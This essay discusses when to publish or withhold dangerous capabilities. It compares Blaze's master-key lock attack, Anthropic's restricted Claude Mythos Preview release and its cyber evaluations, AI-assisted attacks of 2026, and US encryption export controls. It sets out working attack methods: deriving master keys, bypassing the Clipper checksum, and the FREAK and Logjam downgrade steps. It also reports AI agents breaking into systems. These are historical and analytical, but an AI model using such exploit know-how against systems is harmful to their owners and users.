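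A good defence helps only if it reaches the people who need it. A website's operator can repair the site for every visitor at once, but a repair that millions of people must each make at their own expense will spread slowly, if at all. All these considerations matter more when the possible harm is greater. Researchers can also choose whether to publish a general insight, working code or a finished tool, each of which helps different people.

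Publishing an ordinary software flaw tends to make people safer. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since software has a steady supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in door locks. In many offices and apartment buildings, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. In 2003, the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key. A pin lock opens when every pin is at the right height, and in a typical master-keyed lock each pin has two right heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. A tenant can cut copies of their key that each differ from it at one pin. If an altered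 copy still opens the door, the tenant has found the master's height at that pin. For a lock with six pins and ten possible heights per pin, this takes at most 54 trials, although there are a million possible keys.

Blaze's method needs little skill or money, so publishing it let many people use it who would not have thought of it themselves. Blaze wrote that the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have required every building owner to buy new locks and lose the convenience of a single key. Publication helped owners who had relied on these locks to protect something valuable, but the method would keep working for years on everyone else's doors. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. He had followed the computer security custom of publishing flaws, but nobody could fix the locks by sending out a patch.

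Factory controllers and medical devices can run for years without updates, which makes them more like the lock than a web browser. Even within computer security, then, the case for publishing a flaw depends on how quickly the affected users can install a repair.

### A flaw and a model that finds flaws

A bug report describes one weakness and loses most of its danger once users have installed the patch. A model that finds flaws is still useful to an attacker after that, because it can search the patched program again or search another one. No single patch can therefore remove the reason for withholding the model, as it can for a bug report.

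The developer could instead wait while defenders use the model to find and repair as many flaws as they can. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. How much waiting helps depends partly on whether attackers would later find the same flaws. For example, defenders might repair 100 of a program's 1,000 flaws. If the model finds mostly the same 100 whoever runs it, attackers who get it later will find few that are still open. If each search finds a more or less random 100, about 90 of those the attackers find will still be open, and they may need only one.

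According to Arora and colleagues, the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding flaws did not improve software enough to outweigh the harm of disclosing them. If he was right, software contains so many flaws that fixing some of them makes little difference. His evidence came from flaws that people had found, mostly slowly. A model that searches much faster might run out of flaws it can find, but a better model could then find others.

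Defenders must also get their patches installed. The honeypot results suggest that attackers learn from a patch and take advantage of the delay before users install it. A model that reads code well could help attackers learn faster by comparing the old and new versions of a program. If defenders use a model to produce patches faster than users install them, they may temporarily give attackers more targets.

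The comparison is weaker still for harms that don't involve software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with an update. Companies can require a second check before they transfer money, but each company has to adopt the rule and its staff have to follow it. Telling the public that voices can be faked helps, but it may also make people distrust genuine calls.

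Automatic detection could in principle serve as the patch. But a phone company trying to catch fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers. Attackers can also adapt. When Grover's developers removed the machine-written articles that their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the remaining ones until they trained it on many new examples.

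The difference between a flaw and a model also affects how long a delay should be. Security researchers often wait about a month before publishing a flaw so that the vendor can write a patch. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, cited this custom when he criticised OpenAI for waiting several months. But OpenAI had no vendor to notify and no repair to wait for, so the custom did not support a delay of a month or longer.

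Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue from general properties of the two fields, without data on AI misuse, and they expect the effect to vary by case. Their conclusion is a good reason not to assume that publication helps defenders, but it is weak evidence about any particular model.

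### Openness about a system, and possession of it

On the opposing side, Hall and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes of early software vendors. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to redact their findings. The security field went through similar conflicts before vendors began to welcome reports and pay for them. Companies also warned then that openness would harm innovation, but it doesn't appear to have crippled the software industry.

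They also point out that most people cannot judge an AI system for themselves, and often cannot avoid one that an employer or a welfare office has chosen. Most people don't understand encryption either, but they benefit from it because independent experts can examine how it works. However, Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that public code is safer only if people actually study it and the developers fix any flaws this reveals.

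This is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine AI systems. It is a weaker argument for releasing weights, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that transparency in security does not require disclosing every detail. On misuse, they compare AI with encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which protect dissidents and journalists as well as criminals. But they call the parallel limited and say the decision depends on context.

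Kerckhoffs's principle applies most directly to a model's safeguards. A filter is poor if it blocks harmful requests only as long as attackers don't know how it works, and outside testing would help to show this. The weights are different because they are what the safeguards protect. A developer can keep them private and still publish its test results, explain its safeguards and let researchers attack the hosted model without fear of a lawsuit.

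Coordinated disclosure also works well for many flaws in a hosted model, because the developer can patch the model centrally. But researchers may not know whom to tell. Hall and colleagues ask whether a researcher who finds a model reproducing private records from its training data should inform the developer, the owner of the data or the people in the records, whose interests may conflict.

Explaining a system and handing it over are harder to separate for AI than for a cipher. An outsider can evaluate a cipher from its published design because the design works the same way whatever the key. A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data and weights, so an outsider can learn little about its biases or what it has memorised from a description of the untrained model. Researchers who can only send requests to the trained model will miss some of this. Keeping the weights secret therefore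 limits scrutiny, though a developer can reduce this problem by giving independent researchers deeper access.

Hall and colleagues' own case study, on anonymous data, shows why the distinction still matters. Around the 2000s, organisations such as Netflix and AOL published records of what their users had watched or searched for, after removing the names. Researchers showed they could still identify some users, and published their methods. As a result, organisations became more careful about what they released and computer scientists developed better mathematical definitions of privacy, but nobody could take back the records already published.

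## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software so they could fix its flaws before attackers obtained a similar model.

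Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, an update of Mythos Preview that lacks some of the usual safeguards and went only to vetted users (ForkLog, 2026). A suspension under American export controls interrupted access that month, but Anthropic itself had already stopped withholding models of this class from the public.

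### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

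Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic also said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

Anthropic set no end date for the restriction, but it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model. Anthropic itself would judge whether it had met this condition. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards, and 18 days later it released Fable 5.

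### What Anthropic claimed, and what outsiders could check

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. To stop many copies of the model from finding the same flaw, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each report was real and important.

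The oldest flaw they found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can confirm which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of a confirmed stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic overflowed and placed it both below the gap and above everything already confirmed. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

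Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use in an attack. The age of a flaw shows how hard it was to notice, but not how dangerous it is.

In the most widely quoted result, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security vendor Echo, reports that Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 72.4 per cent of 250 trials, but it did not have to find the flaws. Anthropic had also removed the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a hijacked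 web page, so a success would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

Most of the other claims were difficult to check in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Instead, it published hashes of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had the same report in April. Until then, readers cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

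The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that the tests could not show how it would do against good defences.

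Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and on exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. However, Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that had already been heavily audited and scanned by other AI tools.

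The security expert Bruce Schneier was much harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, called the project a fantastic public relations move, and objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust. Epoch AI's review partly supports his claim about finding flaws. His objection about trust has less force for Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, which AISI had tested independently.

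| Claim | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found decades-old flaws | The published examples, in full, because their patches are public |
| It wrote 181 Firefox exploits, against 2 | Little: Anthropic designed and ran the test, and no outsider has replicated it |
| It found thousands of serious flaws | Hashes at first, then individual reports as Anthropic published them |
| It can carry out a long attack | AISI's results, for simulated networks without defenders |
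| It is much better than earlier models at finding flaws | Disputed, because spending on the search rose at the same time |

Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that reason did not apply to everything in the table. Mozilla had already patched the Firefox flaws used in the test, so independent researchers with access to the model could have repeated the test without endangering anyone.

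The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Echo later looked at 27 flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by the software's maintainers. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password, and the maintainers rated the flaw low. The model had access to the code but no information about how people had set up the software.

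### How soon others caught up

The value of the restriction depended on Anthropic's lead. In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as an early version of Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. But the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no other model had solved. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 3 successes from 6 with much confidence, but Epoch AI's larger set of tests also put GPT-5.5 behind Mythos Preview, by about four months of ordinary progress.

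Attackers who rely on downloaded models had to wait longer. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. It still trailed the leading closed models at exploiting vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also restricted access to some of its models. In April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted users. In September it released GPT-6 Astra more widely but kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, while the public version refused advanced cyber requests. This restriction is narrower than the one on Mythos Preview, which also kept the model from people who wanted it for medicine or ordinary programming. Anthropic had made a similar division in June between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The narrower approach deprives the public of less, but it relies on safeguards to detect dangerous requests, whereas a developer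 that withholds the whole model only has to control who can log in.

Even that control may have failed, since the press reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview during the restriction. This is less serious than theft of the weights because a developer can cut off an intruder who is using a hosted model, but the intruder would still know about any flaws they had already found.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

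Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave the first results. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update did not give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired.

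There is more data on open-source software because Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws. The November figures (Anthropic, 2026) include flaws found by Anthropic models other than Mythos Preview.

| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as a share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

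By May, maintainers had done only slightly better with serious flaws, patching 75 of 530. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If this average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slow cases, which were the majority at that point. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day limit before publication, and Anthropic expected more patches soon. More had arrived by the November count, but Anthropic sent new reports much faster than maintainers dealt with the old ones.

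Even the figure of 629 is uncertain. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings, and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment before publication, and the difference between the two counts remains unexplained.

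There were too few people to fix the flaws. Someone must confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair that does not break anything else, and release it, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. These came from many senders, not just Anthropic. The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July, as Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced.

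Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gave the most detailed account of what such reports contain. In November, after curl had joined a new scanning service from Anthropic, the project received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report was so wrong that its proposed change would have created the weakness it described. He considered the quality of the reports high, since 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but thought the service labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if later reports were as trivial. But curl is unusually well tested, and less carefully maintained projects may have more serious flaws.

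Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The duplicate reports made work for his colleagues, but they are encouraging for the head start because they suggest that an attacker with a similar tool would find many flaws that defenders already knew about.

An experiment in October provides contrary evidence. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI spent about $1.2 million in computing to run an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and obtained 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic had already found flaws of this type in the kernel with Mythos Preview in the spring, so six months of searching by defenders had left hundreds for another model to find. OpenAI was also acting as a defender and said it was reporting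 the flaws, but they were still open when the first head start ended.

A patch must then reach users before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) stress this danger in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. For example, an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux's networking code that an attacker could exploit without an account on the machine. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute Linux to many organisations, had not yet finished theirs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw signs that someone was already searching for vulnerable ones. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by early November.

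The head start therefore worked best for organisations that could repair their own code, such as Mozilla. Anthropic's business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than open-source maintainers did. But they used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. For them, being able to write and install patches mattered more than access to the restricted model.

### Defenders without access

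Glasswing's first members were mostly large organisations, many with their own security teams. This made sense because one repair in Linux or a browser protects millions of people who never need the model. But a hospital or a town's water company also runs software written or configured specially for it, and nobody at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation will search that software for flaws. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). It also offered smaller defenders tools built on its public models, and let security professionals apply to use those models without some of the safeguards. In October it combined these arrangements into a programme with three levels of access, which includes its most capable models.

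Safeguards can also shut out defenders who do have access to a model. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Investigators asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they used open-weight models instead.

An investigator who wants to know what a piece of attack code does must show it to the model, and so must an attacker who wants to improve it. A filter that checks only the request cannot reliably tell the two apart. The developer can if it has already checked the investigator's identity, which is the purpose of vetted access. But people who have just discovered a break-in may not have applied in advance, and they cannot wait days for approval.

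The case supports keeping some capable models available without a central gatekeeper. It doesn't show that every model should be open, because the investigators were able to do the job with open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also shows a limit of withholding models as a precaution, since restrictions on customers don't protect against an attack that comes from a developer's own tests, as this one did.

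### The attacks of late 2026

If the head start had failed badly, attackers would probably have exploited many more flaws. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year but that the number attackers exploited was not growing. This is reassuring, though it covers only a few weeks after the release of Fable 5, and organisations often discover a break-in long after it happens.

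The news was more alarming in the autumn. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026), in Fortune, reports attacks on military and spy agencies, including a break-in at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian report based on a Financial Times article, lists other 2026 attacks on the control systems of American water companies and on supermarket freezers in Europe. The timing and number of these attacks do not show that AI was responsible, because hackers broke into such systems before capable models existed.

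In November, failures at Microsoft, several banks and the American aviation regulator, which halted flights for hours, led to talk of a coordinated attack. Skinner (2026) reported in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* that US officials had found no evidence of one and blamed the halted flights on problems during an upgrade of old equipment. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which also draws on the Financial Times, officials linked several of the failures to hurried software updates. If organisations were hurrying because AI had made flaws easier to find, those outages were partly a result of the effort to defend against attacks.

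The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger in other cases. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. In the United States, the FBI warned in mid-November about ARTEX, open-source software that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against energy, healthcare and other organisations, and some gained privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI text quoted in *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages* (Laila, 2026).

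These reports trace attacks to AI agents, but they do not show that the agents ran on Mythos Preview or any other restricted model. ARTEX is the software around a model, so its name does not identify the model. Fully automated attacks still seem unusual. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 7,100 in all of 2025, but none of the attacks its team analysed was run entirely by AI. The yearly total had risen almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

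We can't judge the head start from these attacks without knowing how the attackers got in. If they stole a password or tricked an employee, fixing every flaw in the software would not have stopped them. If they used a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in April and nobody had patched, the delay gave defenders a warning that they failed to use. Garrity found that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws Anthropic had made public by November, but that count cannot include flaws that are still secret.

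## Encryption, 1975–2000: controls that failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). An eavesdropper can try every possible string, but each extra bit doubles the work. For most of the twentieth century, armed forces and diplomats were almost the only people who needed encryption. But from the 1970s, computers increasingly sent payments, medical records and business plans over lines that strangers could tap.

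Intelligence agencies had good reason to want strong encryption kept from foreigners. The Allies had learned a great deal in the Second World War by breaking German and Japanese codes, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) later intercepted other countries' communications on a large scale. Strong encryption could make what it collected unreadable. Even weak encryption would make interception harder if enough people used it, as Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Encrypted messages stand out as interesting when few people send them, but when many do, the agency cannot tell which to keep.

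### From papers to products

Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos Preview because it had built the model and held the weights, whereas the NSA wanted to hold back discoveries that other people had made.

In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* describes how an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of a 1977 cryptography conference that distributing such work could be a federal crime. Scientific American had described RSA and offered readers the full paper by post. About 7,000 people asked for it, but the researchers held it back. Mark Miller, a 20-year-old student, obtained a copy, photocopied it at several shops and posted it anonymously to hobbyist groups and magazines.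 The pressure delayed the paper's publication by about a year, until a journal printed it in 1978.

The government also sought the kind of power over cryptography research that it claimed over nuclear weapons research, where information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. Diffie and Landau call the government's effort a dramatic failure. Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography and both worked for a computer company, so they were not neutral, but the committee did give the NSA much less than it wanted.

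The government had more success controlling products. American law treated encryption as a munition, like tanks and missiles. An exporter needed an individual licence and had to name the final customer, which a company selling through dealers often could not do. Approval could take months. Separate rules for dual-use goods took account of whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. Under the munitions rules, officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get equivalent equipment from another country, so they never had to consider marginal risk.

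In 1992, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security to quickly approve products that used two of the company's ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. The table shows how long a code-breaking machine built in 1998 would need for keys of different lengths, assuming it could test 88 billion keys a second whatever the cipher.

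| Key length | Where it was used | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software that companies could readily export from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977 | 9.5 days |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip, 1993 | About 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | PGP | More than 100 billion billion years |

### A program in a book

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in 1991. It let ordinary people encrypt their email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a weapon, then dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. It was trying to stop the export of PGP even though researchers in Switzerland had developed IDEA, the program's main cipher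 from its second version on.

By then an engineer named Phil Karn had shown that the export rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. According to the podcaster Jack Rhysider, Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the code for several ciphers, and officials said yes. When he asked about a floppy disk containing some of the same code, they said no. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this difference. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and shipped it to European bookshops. Anyone who scanned the pages could rebuild the program.

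The government did not challenge the book, probably because it expected to lose. The First Amendment protects publishing, and a court would have been reluctant to stop a university from selling a book. But the contents were as dangerous on paper as on disk, so officials were enforcing a distinction unrelated to the harm they feared.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government tried to use the Clipper chip to offer the public stronger encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt their communications. The chip used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when police had legal authority for a wiretap. Officials persuaded AT&T to put the chip in an encrypting telephone, and the government bought many of the phones.

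At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the key to that conversation. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the block passed a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later published the attack on master-keyed locks, pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then send that block instead of the real one. The receiving chip would accept it, but the police could not recover the key from it.

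The flaw Blaze found let criminals use the government's own strong cipher without leaving a key for the police, so the police would be able to tap only people who hadn't used the workaround. It didn't let criminals listen to other people's calls. Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who fought the controls in court, told Rhysider that Blaze's work showed that a door built for the good guys will also admit the bad guys. That warning is often fair, but it doesn't describe this flaw. The government adopted the chip as a standard, but few people bought it.

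Officials then tried to get the same access through the export rules. In 1996 they offered to let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years if the companies promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea. The government dropped this condition in September 1998, before the two years had ended.

### The review, the courts and the retreat

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for an independent review. The council chose sixteen experts, many of them former government officials. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to support the government. Instead, it concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. Thirteen members had received security clearances and could see secret evidence, so the government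 could not easily argue that they would have agreed with it if they had known more. But the panel could only advise, and the Clinton administration did not immediately change its policy.

The courts had more power. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his cipher on the internet. The rules required him to submit it for review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. He won in a district court and then, in 1999, in the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeals court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing by a larger panel, but the government changed the rules first and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he wanted to put encryption code online and teach it to foreign students. He lost in 1998, but in April 2000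 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code and sent his case back to the lower court.

Two federal rulings of the period, which Reason counts as major legal victories, increased the risk that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls, but neither Bernstein nor Junger won a final judgment that did so. The government retreated under several pressures at once. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives by 1999, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers had little incentive to put strong encryption in that software if they could not export it.

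The new rules of 14 January 2000 largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. Companies could sell mass-market products abroad after a single review, and programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that officials kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". The administration rewrote the rules itself and so avoided a law that would have limited its discretion.

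### Strong encryption abroad, weak encryption at home

By 1999 the controls were not keeping strong encryption from foreigners. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the study, and two of its five authors worked for an American security company. The count does not show how many people used each product.

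Some foreign companies found customers. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided, and won half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by an advisory group to the US government, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program that encrypted the traffic of a 40-bit American browser with a 128-bit key. In these cases the controls did not keep the messages readable, and they moved business to companies over which the NSA had less influence.

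American officials also defended DES as secure for longer than they should have. They claimed that companies and foreign governments could not break it, or would need months and computer networks costing millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine to test the claim. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) says the machine cost well under $250,000 and took less than a year to build. In July 1998 it found a DES key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days. A foreign intelligence service could have afforded dozens of such machines. Two months later the government allowed freer export of 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

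### How a weak option became a hole for everyone

The export rules did their most lasting damage through a feature that programmers added to comply with them. In the 1990s, Netscape designed SSL, later called TLS, to protect connections between browsers and websites. American websites had to serve both domestic browsers with strong encryption and exported ones with weak encryption, so the browser started each connection by sending a list of the methods it supported, and the server chose one. Some of these methods were deliberately weak "export-grade" versions, which for RSA meant a key of at most 512 bits.

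RSA keys are longer than those in the earlier table because attackers do not need to try every key. Each RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can decrypt the messages. Researchers first factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999. By 2015, factoring one took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing.

Browsers had stopped asking for export-grade encryption by then, so it should not have mattered that many servers still offered it. But the code for handling it remained in widely used software. In 2015, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, discovered an attack called FREAK. The cryptographer Matthew Green sets out the steps in *Attack of the week* (2015):

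1. The browser asks a website for ordinary, strong RSA encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server still supports that option, so it sends a 512-bit key with its own genuine signature.
4. The browser should reject a key of a type it didn't request, but a bug makes it accept.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and can now decrypt whatever the browser encrypts with it.
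6. The browser uses the weak key to send the secret that will protect the rest of the connection, and the attacker reads it.
7. The attacker can then read everything the two sides send and change it on the way.

Factoring an export-grade RSA key took several hours, too long to do while a user waited for a page to load. But some servers used the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could factor it in advance and then use it against every vulnerable visitor. Beurdouche and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a quarter of secure web servers still supported export-grade RSA. They demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

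*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a second attack, Logjam, which exploited the design of TLS itself and did not need a bug in the browser. It targeted Diffie–Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret, which uses a large prime number that can be public. The attacker again changed the browser's request to the export-grade version, and the server replied with a signed 512-bit prime. The signature covered the prime but not the name of the method, so the attacker could relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman and the browser would accept it.

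The attack threatened 8.4 per cent of the secure websites among the most popular million, and 92 per cent of those vulnerable sites used one of two primes. After a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

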